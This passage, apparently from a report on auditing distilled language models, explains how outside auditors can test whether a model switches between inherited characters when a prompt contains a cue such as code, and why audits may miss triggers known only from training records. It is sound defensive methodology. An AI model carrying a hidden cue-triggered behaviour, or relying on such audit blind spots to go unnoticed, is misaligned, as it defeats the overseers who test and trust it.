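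A stricter correction for multiple comparisons makes real effects harder to detect, so it is better to have fewer primary comparisons. The tester can choose one in advance, such as the difference in resemblance to A between the subject mixture and the random mixture, and treat the rest as exploratory unless they survive correction.

Before seeing any answers from the two-teacher students, the tester should also write down the contexts, the unrelated habits, and which changes would count as adaptation.

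Automated searches for cues can produce false positives. Suppose a student uses A's example name half the time whatever the prompt, and a search tries 1,000 harmless cues with 20 answers each. About one cue will produce that name in 17 or more answers by chance. The tester should therefore confirm cues on different questions from those used to find them, preferably with students from new training runs.

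### What an outside auditor can conclude

An auditor without access to the weights, teachers or training records can still show that a model's behaviour depends on context. The auditor can sample one prompt repeatedly, test each topic in each format, put several questions in one message and check whether unrelated habits change together. If the model changes the names it uses in examples, how it rounds numbers and which values it favours whenever a prompt contains code, that is good evidence that it switches between two characters. The auditor still can't tell where either character came from, because separate batches of training data could have the same effect as separate teachers.

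Some comparison with possible teachers is feasible using public models. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) trained an attribution method on text from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The method assigned two students distilled from GPT to the GPT family, although one was built on Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama-3.1-8B. An auditor could apply such a method separately to a model's answers on mathematics and on advice. If the nearest family differed between the two, the auditor would have reason to investigate, but would first have to check that the same prompts don't produce the same change in unrelated models. Closely related teachers would be hard to tell apart this way. Rawat and colleagues' score is more accurate, but it requires token probabilities and an earlier checkpoint.

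Resemblance to one suspected teacher is weak evidence of inheritance until the auditor has compared the model with others. Kimi K3's answers were statistically indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6's on seven of eight personality measures, but GLM 5.2 matched Claude almost as well, and Kimi's results on the safety tests were also close to GPT-5.2's. The researchers suggest that any Claude text in Kimi's training merged into its single default character. That fits their data, but without testing models distilled from known teachers, they couldn't distinguish this explanation from the ordinary similarity between well-trained assistants.

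The service around a model can also distort the results. When the same researchers asked Kimi about sensitive Chinese topics, Moonshot's interface returned an error for 40 of 48 requests before they reached the model, so those results reflect the filter, not Kimi's values. Hidden system prompts and unannounced changes to a model can also affect what it calls itself. An auditor should therefore record the date and provider of every answer and repeat a few baseline questions at the start and end of the study.

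If an outside auditor finds no switch, the model may still have one triggered by a cue that only the training records would suggest. The auditor can report how consistent the model was in the contexts tested and the smallest switch the sample size would have let them detect, but not that the model has one stable persona.
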